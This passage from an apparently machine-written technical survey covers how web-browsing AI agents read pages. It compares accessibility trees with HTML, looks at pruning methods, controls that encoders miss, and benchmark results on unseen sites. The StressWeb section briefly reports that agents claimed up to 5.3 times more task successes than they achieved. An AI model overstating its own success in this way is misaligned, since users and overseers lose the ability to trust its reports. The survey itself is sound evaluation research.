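In a sample of 50 failed tasks, selecting the wrong regions contributed to 10% and wrong actions by the main model to 90%. Some failures had more than one cause. These results may overstate how well the method works on unseen sites. WebArena's pages have consistent accessibility trees, and Kwon and Lee have not yet tested the method on live websites. They also left most cluttered pages out of the training data. GPT-5 mini divided 21,974 real pages into regions, and they kept only the 2,052 on which it then found no badly formed region. They attribute most of the rejections to clutter on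 the websites, which an agent would also encounter in use.

### The accessibility tree against full HTML

Most of these methods date from a time when models could not read a whole page, or read it badly. Enomoto and colleagues tested in *Read More, Think More* whether newer models still benefit from a short observation. They gave 330 WorkArena tasks to agents that read either the accessibility tree or the full HTML:

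| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | +8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large reasoning budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | +11.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 39.7% | 32.1% | −7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | −7.9 |
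| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | −18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | −14.6 |

Stronger models did better with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while most weaker ones did worse. More reasoning also increased the benefit of HTML, as the two rows for GPT-5.1 show. GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss-20b were nine points apart with the accessibility tree and 46 points apart with HTML. A developer who tested page formats on a small model could easily choose the wrong format for a large one.

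GPT-5.1 used an average of 56,653 input tokens per step with HTML, about eight times the 6,720 it used with the accessibility tree. Adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree brought the average to only 7,446 tokens, but raised GPT-5.1's success rate only to 59.7%.

The layout of the text explains some of the difference. The HTML used tags, while the accessibility tree used indentation. When both used tags, GPT-5.1's gain from HTML shrank from 17.5 points to 13.3. When both used indentation, Gemini's shrank from 11.2 points to 2.7. The weaker models did worse with HTML in either format.

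Enomoto and colleagues then counted the actions that the browser rejected. GPT-5.1 and Gemini made fewer such errors with HTML, while gpt-oss-20b made more. Two kinds of error explain much of this pattern. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini with a small reasoning budget invented many more indexes, but Gemini with a large budget did not. All the models, especially the stronger ones, clicked less often on elements covered by other elements when they read HTML.

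The second result is likely due to the style information in this experiment's HTML, which showed which elements cover others. A model could use it to see that, say, an open menu was blocking a button. Enomoto and colleagues did not test this explanation by removing the style information. If they are right, adding a short note about covered elements to the accessibility tree might give part of the benefit with far fewer tokens.

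The gains were also concentrated in a few kinds of task. Converting the published figures into tasks gives these approximate changes when the models switched to HTML:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | GPT-5.1, high | gpt-oss-20b, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering a list | 60 | +29 | +3 |
| Sorting a list | 60 | +22 | −7 |
| Reading charts | 40 | +10 | +1 |
| Filling in forms | 50 | −6 | −18 |
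| Ordering from a catalogue | 90 | +2 | −37 |
| Searching a knowledge base | 10 | +1 | −4 |
| Using menus | 20 | 0 | 0 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, filtering accounted for about 39 of the 48 additional tasks. All of WorkArena runs on one company's software, so a single awkward filter or sorting control could greatly affect the totals. HTML might help much less on a site where the accessibility tree describes those controls better. Even GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with HTML on forms, which are a large part of what people want browser agents to do.

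### Later tests on more varied pages

The same team's follow-up, *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), included real websites. It compared 11 ways of handling HTML on 33 WorkArena tasks and 300 single steps from WebLINX.

The researchers also developed coverage, a broader measure than recall, because a model may need more than the element it clicks. To choose the cheaper flight, it needs the fares as well as the "Select" buttons. The researchers took successful runs and asked the model which tags, attributes and pieces of text it had used at a step. They removed all of these and ran the agent again. If the agent failed, they narrowed the removed pieces down to a small set whose absence still caused a failure. A pruning method's coverage is the share of these sets that it keeps whole.

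Most of the sets contained a single piece of information. Methods with higher coverage also had higher success rates, even among methods that shortened the page by the same amount. The sets came from only 59 steps in WorkArena and 42 in WebLINX, which is enough to rank the methods roughly but not to distinguish those with similar results.

Different information mattered in the two test sets. Removing all text lowered coverage by 59.5 points on WebLINX's real websites but by only 30.5 points on WorkArena. In WorkArena, the `id` attribute mattered at 16.9% of steps and `class` at 10.2%. On WebLINX, link addresses were the most important attribute, at 16.7%, and `id` was not among the top five. Discarding `id` attributes to save space would do little harm on WebLINX but considerable harm on WorkArena, and an agent on an unseen site can't know in advance which case it faces.

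Pruning also takes time:

| Method | Seconds per WorkArena page | Seconds per WebLINX page |
|---|---|---|
| Program tuned to the test set | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Keeping only what is in the accessibility tree | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Ranking with a dual encoder | 2.95 | 1.13 |
| Prune4Web | 28.32 | 20.14 |
| FocusAgent | 105.69 | 78.71 |

With the full HTML, an entire WorkArena step took 65.7 seconds, so FocusAgent needed more time to shorten the page than the agent needed to read all of it and act. The comparison puts Prune4Web and FocusAgent at a disadvantage, because the team ran them with a 397-billion-parameter model. Prune4Web originally used models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and FocusAgent was designed for a smaller model and for accessibility trees, which are much shorter than HTML. The methods that used a language model took longer than the rankers but kept more of the necessary information,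 especially when they had to cut a page heavily.

The best compromise was a pruning program that a language model had revised repeatedly to raise its coverage on training examples. It kept about a fifth of the HTML. With Qwen3.5-122B choosing the actions, steps on WorkArena became 2.2 times as fast and the agent kept 84% of its original success rate. On WebLINX, steps were 3.1 times as fast and the agent kept 89%. Some of the program's advantage over the rankers came from rules about page structure. In one case, the rankers dropped a necessary control because its text shared no words with the goal, while the program kept it because of its element type.

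Even this method reduced the agent's success by more than a tenth in exchange for speed, although it had training examples from the same test sets. The WebLINX steps came from the part of the dataset with familiar websites, so they can't show how well a tuned program works on a site that wasn't in its training data. On an unseen site, a strong model will probably do better with more of the page, if time and money allow. A weaker model may still need the accessibility tree, because the length of the HTML hurts it more than the details help.

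## Controls that are missing or mislabelled on arbitrary sites

Pruning can only remove elements that the encoder has found. On a site nobody prepared for, the encoder misses some controls, lists others under the wrong name, and lists some that don't work. Even a low rate of these faults adds up over a task. If the encoder randomly left out 2% of the controls an agent needed, and no other route existed, the agent would fail about 14% of tasks with 7.3 actions, the average in Mind2Web (1 − 0.98<sup>7.3</sup> ≈ 0.14).

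### Controls the encoder doesn't recognise

The simple encoder missed the flight page's date picker, a plain container whose click handler comes from a script. The usual repair is to query the browser for event listeners, as such handlers are called. That works here because the script attaches its handler to the container itself. But the developer could also have written the script this way:

```html
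<script>
  document.addEventListener("click", event => {
    if (event.target.closest(".date-box")) openCalendar();
  });
</script>
```

The page behaves as before when the date picker's click handler is moved to the document. A click on an element also triggers the handlers of the elements that contain it, so one handler on the document can serve every control by checking where the click landed. But the browser now reports a handler on the document and none on the date picker, so the date picker is missing from the list again.

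In *SpiderSapien*, Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) report finding this pattern while building a program that explores web applications for security weaknesses. In Piwigo, a photo gallery application, one button is a styled `label` element, and a global handler from the script library jQuery responds to clicks on it. Scanners that rely on tags or event listeners miss it. The accessibility organisation WebAIM (2025) found jQuery on 59% of a million popular home pages, although this doesn't show how many of them handle clicks this way.

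SpiderSapien instead uses hints that sites give to people. It treats an element as clickable if the mouse pointer turns into a hand over it or if the Tab key can reach it. If the pointer turns into a text cursor, it treats the element as a text field, which catches editors built from plain containers. In its better run on Piwigo, SpiderSapien executed 50,996 lines of the server's code, compared with 17,075 for YuraScanner, which relies on event listeners. Olsson and colleagues credit the detection method for the improvement, but the two scanners also explore pages differently.

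These hints also depend on the developer. If the style sheet makes the date picker look like a field but keeps the ordinary arrow pointer, SpiderSapien's check misses it. Elements also inherit the pointer style from the element that contains them, so a clickable card with a photo, a title and a price can become four options unless the encoder drops the inner ones.

Other programs use looser clues. Tang and Shin's agent accepts any visible element whose class name contains a word such as "button", "toggle" or "select". The date picker's class, `date-box`, contains none of these words, and the agent would mistakenly accept a heading with the class `selected`. *Explorer* (2025) describes a program that moves the mouse across the screen and compares screenshots, assuming that a control changes appearance under the pointer. This method doesn't rely on markup, but it is slow and finds nothing on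 a page that doesn't react to hovering.

Looser rules also let in elements that do nothing. *ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) collected training data from many websites and found images that developers had given the role "button" although clicking them had no effect. The most direct way to find such elements is to click everything, as *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did on two self-hosted applications, a code-hosting site and an online shop. Its program clicked about 1,000 points on each page of the code-hosting site, recorded what happened, and blocked any request that would have left the page or changed data. Each click takes at least 0.37 seconds, so a page takes more than six minutes, which is far too slow for an agent working on a task.

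The same experiment suggests that a model can often do without a missing control. Yuan and colleagues found that 15.1% of the working controls on the code-hosting site, and 27.5% of those in the shop, had the same effect as another element. For example, a product's photo and title usually open the same page, so if an encoder misses the photo, the model can still open the page through the title. A date picker is less likely to have a duplicate.

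### Missing and false names

An encoder can find every control and still describe it badly. Suppose the flight page had these three buttons:

```html
<button class="cal"><svg>…</svg></button>
<button class="swap"><svg>…</svg></button>
<button aria-label="Submit form">Search</button>
```

The option list would show them like this:

```
[4] button
[5] button
[6] button "Submit form"
```

Buttons 4 and 5 contain only icons. One opens a calendar and the other swaps the two airports, and the model has to guess which is which. Vardanyan reports that even well-known form builders have unlabelled buttons that open date pickers and menus. The usual fix is to gather text from more places, such as an image's alternative text, the tooltip or the class name. The class `cal` would help here, but the markup Vardanyan reproduces for a single text field has classes such as `geS5n`, which are meaningless to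 a model. A screenshot shows the icon itself, but it uses more tokens and requires a model that can read images.

Some text is present but in the wrong place. Developers often put tooltips and help text at the end of the page to avoid problems with overlapping layers, and don't link them to the fields they explain. A note such as "Use the format DD/MM/YYYY" then appears dozens of lines below the date field, and the model has little reason to connect the two.

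Button 6 has the wrong name. A person sees the word "Search", but `aria-label` takes priority, so the encoder prints "Submit form". A model that has looked at a screenshot and decided to press Search won't find that word in the list. This mistake is harder to notice than a missing name because nothing in the list reveals it. The encoder can also print the visible text when it differs from the computed name, but this doesn't help with an icon button whose `aria-label` the developer copied from the button next to it.

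AI coding tools sometimes introduce these faults when they write or repair pages. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) examined websites that coding agents had written, some of which had unlabelled fields and unnamed buttons. In several runs with added accessibility guidance, the agents wrote longer `aria-label` texts that no longer contained the visible words. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) lists new errors, including empty labels, that an agent made while repairing existing pages. On two pages from the news site Ars Technica, the agent added `aria-hidden` to containers with working controls inside. An encoder that reads the accessibility tree would then miss controls that it could find before the repair.

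### Frames, shadow roots and canvas

Parts of a page can lie where the encoder can't look. A shop, for example, may let a payment company supply the card fields in a frame, a separate document embedded in the page:

```html
<button>Change address</button>
<iframe src="https://pay.example/card-form"></iframe>
<button>Pay now</button>
```

The browser doesn't let a script from one site read a document from another. If a shop's card fields are in a frame from another site, an encoder running as a script in the shop's page will list "Change address" and "Pay now" but not the card fields between them. A model that relies on this list will press "Pay now" and get an error about a field that wasn't listed.

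An encoder that uses CDP can read each frame separately, as Chrome's developer tools do. It then has to distinguish identifiers from different frames and add each frame's position to the coordinates of the controls inside it. It also needs a limit on how many frames it reads, since advertisements often come in frames. The older encoder in Browser Use stopped at 100 frames and five levels of nesting by default, and it read frames from other sites only if the developer enabled this.

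Shadow roots cause a similar problem within a single document. They let a developer package a component so that its inner elements form a separate tree, attached to an ordinary element called the host:

```html
<date-picker></date-picker>
<script>
  const host = document.querySelector("date-picker");
  const root = host.attachShadow({ mode: "closed" });
  root.innerHTML = "<button>Choose a date</button>";
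</script>
```

When a web component puts a button inside a closed shadow root, the user sees the button, but a script that searches the page for `button` elements doesn't find it. The script could enter an open root through the host element's `shadowRoot` property, but that property is null when the root is closed, so an encoder written as a page script lists none of the controls inside the component.

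An encoder that reads the accessibility tree avoids this difficulty because the browser merges the contents of shadow roots into the tree, as Currents' *Building the Eyes of an AI Agent* explains. The list then includes `button "Choose a date"`. The click can still fail if the software's map stores an ordinary XPath or selector, which can't reach elements inside a shadow root. Storing Chrome's internal node number or the button's position on the screen works.

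A canvas is a rectangle on which scripts paint pixels, and Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw most of their working areas this way. Vardanyan notes that neither the DOM nor the accessibility tree contains the individual cells or shapes, so the list has at most one entry for the whole drawing. The encoder can look for controls in a screenshot instead. Liu, Xie and colleagues did this with OmniParser, a program that estimates boxes around controls from an image, on systems that don't expose their controls properly. Small, crowded targets remain difficult. Vardanyan found that vision models often misplace boxes on calendar cells 24 pixels wide, and that numbered labels on such a grid overlap and become unreadable.

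A screenshot taken with Playwright doesn't show the choices in an open standard drop-down menu, because the browser draws them outside the page. The DOM contains the choices, so a text list can include them. For agents that work from images, Liu and colleagues changed the menu's `size` attribute, which makes the browser draw the choices in the page itself.

### Controls that don't work as listed

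When a cookie notice or another dialog covers the flight page, the From and To fields are still in the DOM with the right names and sizes, so a simple encoder still lists them. If the model chooses one, the click lands on whatever covers it. Olsson and colleagues describe a case where a click outside an open dialog closes it, so the scanner loses the form it had just opened.

One repair uses paint order, the order in which the browser draws elements over one another. The encoder starts with the element drawn last and works backwards, recording the area covered so far. If an element's whole rectangle lies within that area, the encoder drops it. Browser Use's older encoder did this by default. Transparent elements make the method less reliable, because an encoder that counts them as covers will drop controls the user can see, while one that ignores them will keep controls under an invisible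 layer that intercepts every click.

The other common repair uses the browser function `document.elementsFromPoint(x, y)`, which lists the elements at a point, starting with the one on top. CAMEL-AI's *How CAMEL Rebuilt Browser Automation*, by the developers of an open-source agent framework, describes running this test at the centre of each control. If another element is on top, the software draws a dashed box around the control or leaves it out. The test handles invisible layers correctly because it finds the element that would receive the click. It has to treat elements inside the control as part of it, or an icon in the middle of a button would count as covering the button. Testing a single point can't show that a banner covers half of a large control, and the function works only for positions currently on the screen.

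Liu and colleagues recommend filtering out doubtful elements aggressively, even if this removes some valid controls. That makes sense for collecting training data, which was their purpose, because a few missing examples do little harm in a large dataset. But an agent in the middle of a task may be unable to continue without the control that was removed.

Visibility checks can also remove a control that works. Browsers draw radio buttons very plainly, so developers often hide them and style their labels as attractive tiles:

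```html
<input type="radio" id="flex" name="fare" style="opacity: 0">
<label for="flex">Flexible ticket</label>
```

Clicking the label selects the radio button. An encoder that rejects transparent elements and chooses the rest by tag leaves out both the `input` and the `label`, so the list has no options for choosing a ticket. The encoder can fix this by listing any visible label that belongs to a hidden input.

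Some controls are visible and uncovered but don't accept the action that the list suggests:

- **Disabled buttons.** With a proper `disabled` attribute, an encoder can print `button "Search" disabled`, and the model can look for a field it has left empty. If the site only turns the button grey, the list shows an ordinary button, and clicking it does nothing.
- **Read-only fields.** A date field may open a calendar when clicked but reject typed text. CAMEL-AI's software checks for the `readonly` attribute, clicks the field, waits half a second and looks for a new input box to type into. This fails if the calendar contains only days to click.
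- **Two controls in one box.** A country filter may have a small arrow that opens a list beside a large label that does something else. Mostafa and Saha (2026), in *RunAgent SuperBrowser*, split such a box into two options.

Other controls need a movement instead of a click. A menu that opens when the mouse passes over "Destinations" appears in the list as a single link, and clicking it may load another page. Giving the model a hover command solves only part of the problem, because nothing in the list suggests that hovering would reveal anything. Price sliders may require dragging, and the model must then work out how far to move the handle. WebAIM's *March 2026 Newsletter* (2026) summarises a rule in the web's accessibility guidelines that anything a user can do by dragging must also work with a simple click or tap, but this helps an agent only on sites that follow the rule.

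### Controls that don't exist yet

No encoder can list the airport suggestions in the flight search before the agent types something. CAMEL-AI's software compares the page before and after typing and reports any new options to the model, but only when the field's role, such as `combobox` or `searchbox`, suggests that a list might appear. If the developer built the field as a plain text box, or if the suggestions arrive after the comparison, the software doesn't report them to the model until the next step, if at all.

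Long lists of results are harder because they can look complete when rows are missing. To save memory, many sites keep only the rows near the visible part of the page in the DOM and replace them as the user scrolls. A search with 150 flights might have only 12 in the DOM, and a model looking for the cheapest would choose the cheapest of those 12. The agent can scroll and read the list again, but it has to record the fares as it goes because the earlier rows and their indexes disappear. The `aria-setsize` attribute can give the full number of rows if the developer has added it.

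Some controls also disappear while the encoder is working. Liu and colleagues mention video players whose buttons fade out after the encoder reads the DOM but before it takes the screenshot. They kept the buttons visible by holding the mouse pointer over the video.

### How common the faults are

WebAIM's yearly survey gives a rough idea of the scale. Its checking program, WAVE, examines the home pages of a million popular websites after their scripts have run, so it reads much the same DOM as an encoder would. In the survey of February 2026, WebAIM (2026) found an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 the year before. These are the shares of home pages with each kind of error, with the 2026 figures as Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) reports them:

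| Error | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text with too little contrast | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Images without alternative text | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Form fields without a label | 48.2% | 51% |
| Empty links | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Empty buttons | 29.6% | 30.6% |

*The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) found that home pages had an average of 6.9 form fields, a third of which lacked a proper label. That is about 2.3 unlabelled fields per page. Only 51% of pages had any unlabelled fields, so those pages averaged between four and five. An agent is therefore likely to find either no unlabelled fields on a page or several.

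Error counts also vary by type of site. In 2025, shopping sites averaged 71.2 errors and travel sites 59.7, compared with 37.2 for government sites. Shopping and travel are among the tasks people most often suggest for browser agents.

These figures are only a proxy for agent failure, partly because many of the errors don't affect an agent. Low contrast accounted for 58% of the errors on the average page in 2025 (29.6 of 51), and it makes no difference to a model that reads text. An empty button may belong to a slideshow that the agent doesn't need for its task. WAVE also counts a field as unlabelled when its only description is a placeholder, though many encoders would print the placeholder.

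WAVE also misses faults that can stop an agent. It can't report the flight page's date picker as a faulty button, because nothing in the markup shows that it is meant to be one. *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?* (2026) explains that automatic checkers find problems visible in the markup and DOM state, but finding problems with links, keyboard use, error messages and focus can require operating the page. The survey also covers only home pages, whereas agents do much of their work in search results, forms and checkouts.

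In the 2026 survey, pages that used ARIA averaged 59.1 errors, and pages without it averaged 42. Pages with ARIA also tend to be more complex, so these averages can't establish Agiledrop's conclusion that wrong ARIA is worse than none, although that may be true of individual controls. WebAIM gave the same warning about its 2025 figures.

### The same components built in nine ways

A controlled test can come closer to measuring how much these faults reduce an agent's success rate. *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, September 2026) compared versions of sixty interactive components, such as menus, dialogs and date pickers, built in plain HTML and with eight popular libraries of ready-made controls. The content and the goal stayed the same. A mid-tier model succeeded in 91% of attempts with plain HTML and in 68.3% to 86.7% with the libraries.

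The gap between plain HTML and the best library could be due to chance. The published examples have three attempts each. If that holds throughout, each implementation had 180 attempts, and the gap is about eight attempts. The gap between plain HTML and MUI, the lowest-scoring library, would be about 41 attempts, which is probably too large to be due to chance.

Gao published detailed results for nine kinds of component. Added up across the eight libraries, they look like this:

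| Component | Plain HTML | Eight libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual list, which keeps only nearby rows in the DOM | 3 of 3 | 21 of 24 |
| Date picker | 3 of 3 | 20 of 24 |
| Drop-down menu | 3 of 3 | 20 of 24 |
| Dialog | 3 of 3 | 16 of 24 |
| Tree menu | 3 of 3 | 10 of 24 |
| Tooltip | 3 of 3 | 10 of 24 |
| Toast, a message that soon disappears | 2 of 3 | 8 of 24 |
| Drawer, a panel that slides in from the side | 2 of 3 | 7 of 24 |
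| Slider | 1 of 3 | 2 of 24 |

Date pickers did fairly well, which suggests that custom ones like the flight page's may be a bigger problem than library ones. Sliders failed almost everywhere, even in plain HTML, so correct markup alone doesn't make dragging easy for an agent.

Gao then repaired faulty components in two stages. Correcting the markup so that each control had the right role, name and state raised success from 43% to 67%. Showing the agent more of the available choices and the current state then raised it to 90%. The second stage added almost as much as the first, even though the markup was already correct.

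A menu for the cabin class shows what the second stage can add. With correct markup, the option list might contain this line:

```
[4] combobox "Cabin class" collapsed
```

The line is accurate, and a person with a screen reader could open the menu and listen to the choices. The agent has to spend a step opening it, without knowing whether it offers what the user wants. After the second repair, the line might read:

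```
[4] combobox "Cabin class" value "Economy"
      choices: "Economy", "Business", "First"
```

Gao's rules also call for messages to stay on the page. An agent sees the page only as a series of snapshots, so it can miss hidden or short-lived information even when every label is right. A "Fare saved" toast may have perfect markup and still disappear before the agent reads the page again. The agent then can't tell whether its click worked, and may repeat it.

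In a separate comparison, adding ARIA and other descriptive data to existing pages made no consistent difference. The agent completed 45 of 60 tasks with the additions and 46 without them. Correcting the markup did help, possibly because it can replace a faulty control with one that works, whereas ARIA only changes the description.

Gao both designed and tested these rules, which are part of Affora, a set of components and guidelines for making sites easier for agents to use. The tests used small and mid-tier models, and stronger ones might handle the faulty versions better. On applications that other people had built, the rules helped mainly where a specific fault was present. In an administration panel called shadcn-admin, the success rate rose from 23% to 64% for controls hidden behind misleading labels, but fell from 93% to 90% for controls that were already visible.

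A fixed set of repairs can miss controls on some sites. WebShop uses hidden radio buttons, which Affora's published rules didn't cover, and the agents completed 9 of 117 attempts both before and after Gao applied the rules. After Gao added a rule for hidden radio buttons, they completed 80 of 117.

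## Measured performance on sites not seen before

How far an agent's success rate falls on unseen sites depends partly on what the test counts as new. If a test holds out only tasks, the agent gets new tasks on sites it was trained on, and may do well because it has already learned their layout. Holding out whole sites removes that advantage, although an agent trained on several airlines' sites will still have learned what booking a flight involves. Holding out a whole subject area, such as travel, removes that advantage too.

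### New tasks, new sites and new subjects

Mind2Web has a test set of each kind. The table gives results for the best MindAct model, and for GPT-3.5, which had no training on the dataset:

| Test set | MindAct, step success | MindAct, task success | GPT-3.5, step success |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar sites | 52.0% | 5.2% | 17.4% |
| New sites | 38.9% | 5.1% | 16.2% |
| New subject areas | 39.6% | 2.9% | 18.6% |

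MindAct's score fell by about 13 points on new sites, and by no more than that when the subject was also new. Deng and colleagues infer that the difficulty comes mainly from the variety of site designs and ways of interacting, rather than from the subject. They suggest that language models can already break common tasks into rough steps, but have difficulty converting those steps into the right clicks on a particular site.

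The three test sets might differ in difficulty. GPT-3.5 was not trained on any of them, and its step success barely varied, which suggests they are similarly hard. GPT-4's step success fell from 36.2% on familiar sites to 30.1% on new sites and 26.4% in new subject areas, but it was tested on only 50 tasks in each set. If that decline is real, harder tasks explain some of MindAct's decline too.

*WebLINX* allows a finer test of the inference, because it separates new sites in a familiar subcategory from new subcategories. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely each action matches the human's in kind, element and text. These are the results for LLaMA-2-13B after training on the dataset:

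| Test set | Score |
|---|---|
| Familiar sites | 37.0 |
| New sites, familiar subcategories | 27.0 |
| Sites from new geographic regions | 25.9 |
| New subcategories | 24.3 |

Scores fell by ten points on new sites and by fewer than three more on new subcategories. This mostly agrees with Deng and colleagues, though a site's subject seems to matter a little. *WebLINX* gives the example of a model that has learned to book a table at one restaurant and can adapt to another, but struggles to book a medical appointment.

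All seven fine-tuned models in the main comparison scored lower on unseen sites than on familiar ones, by 4.8 to 12.4 points. GPT-4V, which was not fine-tuned, dropped only 2.5 points, from 12.9 to 10.4. The fine-tuned LLaMA-2 still scored much higher on unseen sites, at 25.2, but replies score higher when they are written like those of the dataset's annotators, which fine-tuned models have learned to do. GPT-4V lost points for replying to the user in a different style.

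### Why recorded pages penalise other routes

Both datasets consist of recorded pages, so some valid routes count as errors. For example, if the agent clicks a "Deals" link that the worker didn't use, the recording has no copy of the next page, and there is no way to check where the route leads.

This lowers scores on all sites, but it may also exaggerate the gap between familiar and unseen ones. A model trained on a site can learn which of several good routes the workers usually took, but on a new site it has no such examples and loses points for choices that would have worked.

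Simulated sites avoid the problem. Researchers run them on their own servers, the agent can go anywhere on them, and a program checks whether it reached the goal. Researchers can also change one thing at a time. But they have to build every site, so there are never many.

### The same sites in six designs

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) changes the design of sites while keeping the content and the goals fixed. It includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different periods of the web. Some old versions have the search box at the bottom of the page, while version 5 adds icon buttons, suggestions and pop-up advertisements. The 231 goals give 1,386 tasks across the six versions.

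They trained the small model Qwen-3 4B on successful runs from some versions and tested it on all of them, using the accessibility tree as input. These are its success rates:

| Versions used in training | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| 1 | 23.0% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 13.6% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

After training on version 1 alone, the model did about half as well on version 5 as it had with no training. The subject and content were the same, so a change of design is enough to cause a large loss. This supports the inference from Mind2Web better than Mind2Web's own results do. Training on five designs helped with the sixth, but it also gave the model far more examples, which may explain some of the gain, since success rose with the number of examples in a separate test.

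Ishmam and Marino also gave untrained models the same tasks with different kinds of input. The table shows the average over the six versions, with the worst and best version in brackets:

| Input | Qwen-3 VL 8B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | 24.3% (20.4–27.8%) | 15.3% (12.6–19.7%) |
| Accessibility tree | 23.0% (19.4–27.5%) | 18.3% (15.2–21.7%) |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes | 11.9% (2.6–21.4%) | 11.0% (7.4–14.8%) |
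| Plain screenshot | 0.6% (0.3–1.3%) | 8.8% (8.1–10.7%) |

Text gave higher results than numbered boxes, and for Qwen the results were also much steadier. This is probably because the sites' appearance changed more from period to period than their HTML did. Results with plain screenshots also appear steady, but Qwen failed almost every task with them, so its scores could not vary much.

People completed 97.1% of the tasks, so the sites themselves are not hard. The models are small, and a larger one might perform much better with a screenshot.

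### Pages and clicks that misbehave

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) disturbed ten simulated sites in six ways. Eight larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, attempted the same 149 tasks under each condition. Scores are the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching a page or filling in a field correctly, so they aren't comparable with task success rates elsewhere.

| Change to the site | Checkpoints passed |
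|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Split-up text, hidden decoys and altered attributes in the DOM | 50% |
| Elements resized, rotated and moved on the screen | 46% |
| Actions fail at random, with a probability of 35% | 46% |
| Pop-ups interrupt the task | 43% |
| Some controls need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Some controls need a double click, with no notice | 26% |

People passed every checkpoint under every condition. The agents coped fairly well with random failures, presumably because trying again often works. They did badly when a single click selected a control without activating it, and some kept repeating the click. An option list would not have helped, because it would have shown the control with the right name but the wrong operation. This fault caused the largest losses, but it is also the least common, because few ordinary websites require double clicks.

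Noise in the DOM lowered scores by only about four points, even though it should matter most to an agent that reads an option list. These agents also received screenshots, which the noise was not designed to alter, so an agent given only the list might have lost more.

The agents also reported more successes than they achieved, even on the undisturbed sites. When the meaning of a click had changed, they reported up to 5.3 times as many as they achieved.

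### Online-Mind2Web

Live sites have the variety that simulations lack. By early 2025, several companies were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a test on 15 live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that a program that only searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks.

Online-Mind2Web is a harder test, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. More than half the tasks come unchanged from Mind2Web, and the rest are rewritten, borrowed from a related test or new. The Google program solved 22% of a sample of these tasks. Such a test needs upkeep. Of 650 old Mind2Web tasks checked, 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated recording.

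At least two people judged every run:

| Agent | How it acts on the page | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | Elements in a condensed DOM | 28.0% |
| Browser Use | Numbered elements | 30.0% |
| SeeAct | Text options | 30.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | Screen coordinates | 29.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | Screen coordinates | 56.3% |
| OpenAI Operator | Screen coordinates | 61.3% |

Most of the gap in scores probably comes from the models, so the last two rows are weak evidence that coordinates work better than lists. The three agents that used lists all ran on GPT-4o, and the older Claude model did no better with coordinates than they did. A newer model nearly doubled the score with the same general method.

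Browser Use did much worse on long tasks. It completed 55.4% of tasks that took a person up to five steps and 8.1% of those that took eleven or more, according to *Online Mind2Web*, a collection of published scores run by Steel.dev, which sells browser infrastructure.

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard later ran Browser Use and SeeAct with newer models. Its *Online Mind2Web* page gives these scores, among others:

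| Model | Browser Use | SeeAct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 32.0% | 42.3% |
| o3, medium reasoning | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0% | 26.7% |

Browser Use and SeeAct performed about equally overall, averaging 32.2% and 33.4% across the ten model settings tested with both. OpenAI's reasoning models did better in SeeAct and Anthropic's models did better in Browser Use, often by about ten points. With 300 tasks and a single run, a three-point gap could be chance, but a ten-point gap probably isn't.

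The best of these scores, 42.3%, is from a 2025 model, and Princeton has stopped adding new scores. Much higher scores have been reported for newer agents, but these agents don't rely on choosing from a list alone. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller reports 97% for Browser Use's commercial agent on all 300 tasks. The biggest improvement came from letting the agent write Python to read pages and extract data, so the score doesn't measure what a current model would achieve with numbered elements alone.

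Scores also depend heavily on the choice of sites and tasks. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites, including industrial and professional ones. In 100 of the tasks, the agent must operate the site, find a specific fact and report it correctly. *WebFovea* (2026) gives human-checked results on these tasks. Agent-E with GPT-4o completed 9% of them, compared with 28% of Online-Mind2Web, and an agent with the much newer Kimi K3 completed 28%. Scores on popular American consumer sites may therefore be a poor guide to performance on the rest of the web.

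### What a model adds and distorts as judge

A live site has no fixed answer to compare with, and paying people to watch every run is expensive, so researchers often have a language model decide whether the agent succeeded. Unlike a comparison with a recording, a model can accept any valid route, but it also makes errors.

In Xue and colleagues' WebJudge method, a model first lists the task's requirements, such as a location and a minimum rating. It then scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance. Finally, it uses the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the run succeeded. With o4-mini as the judge, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs.

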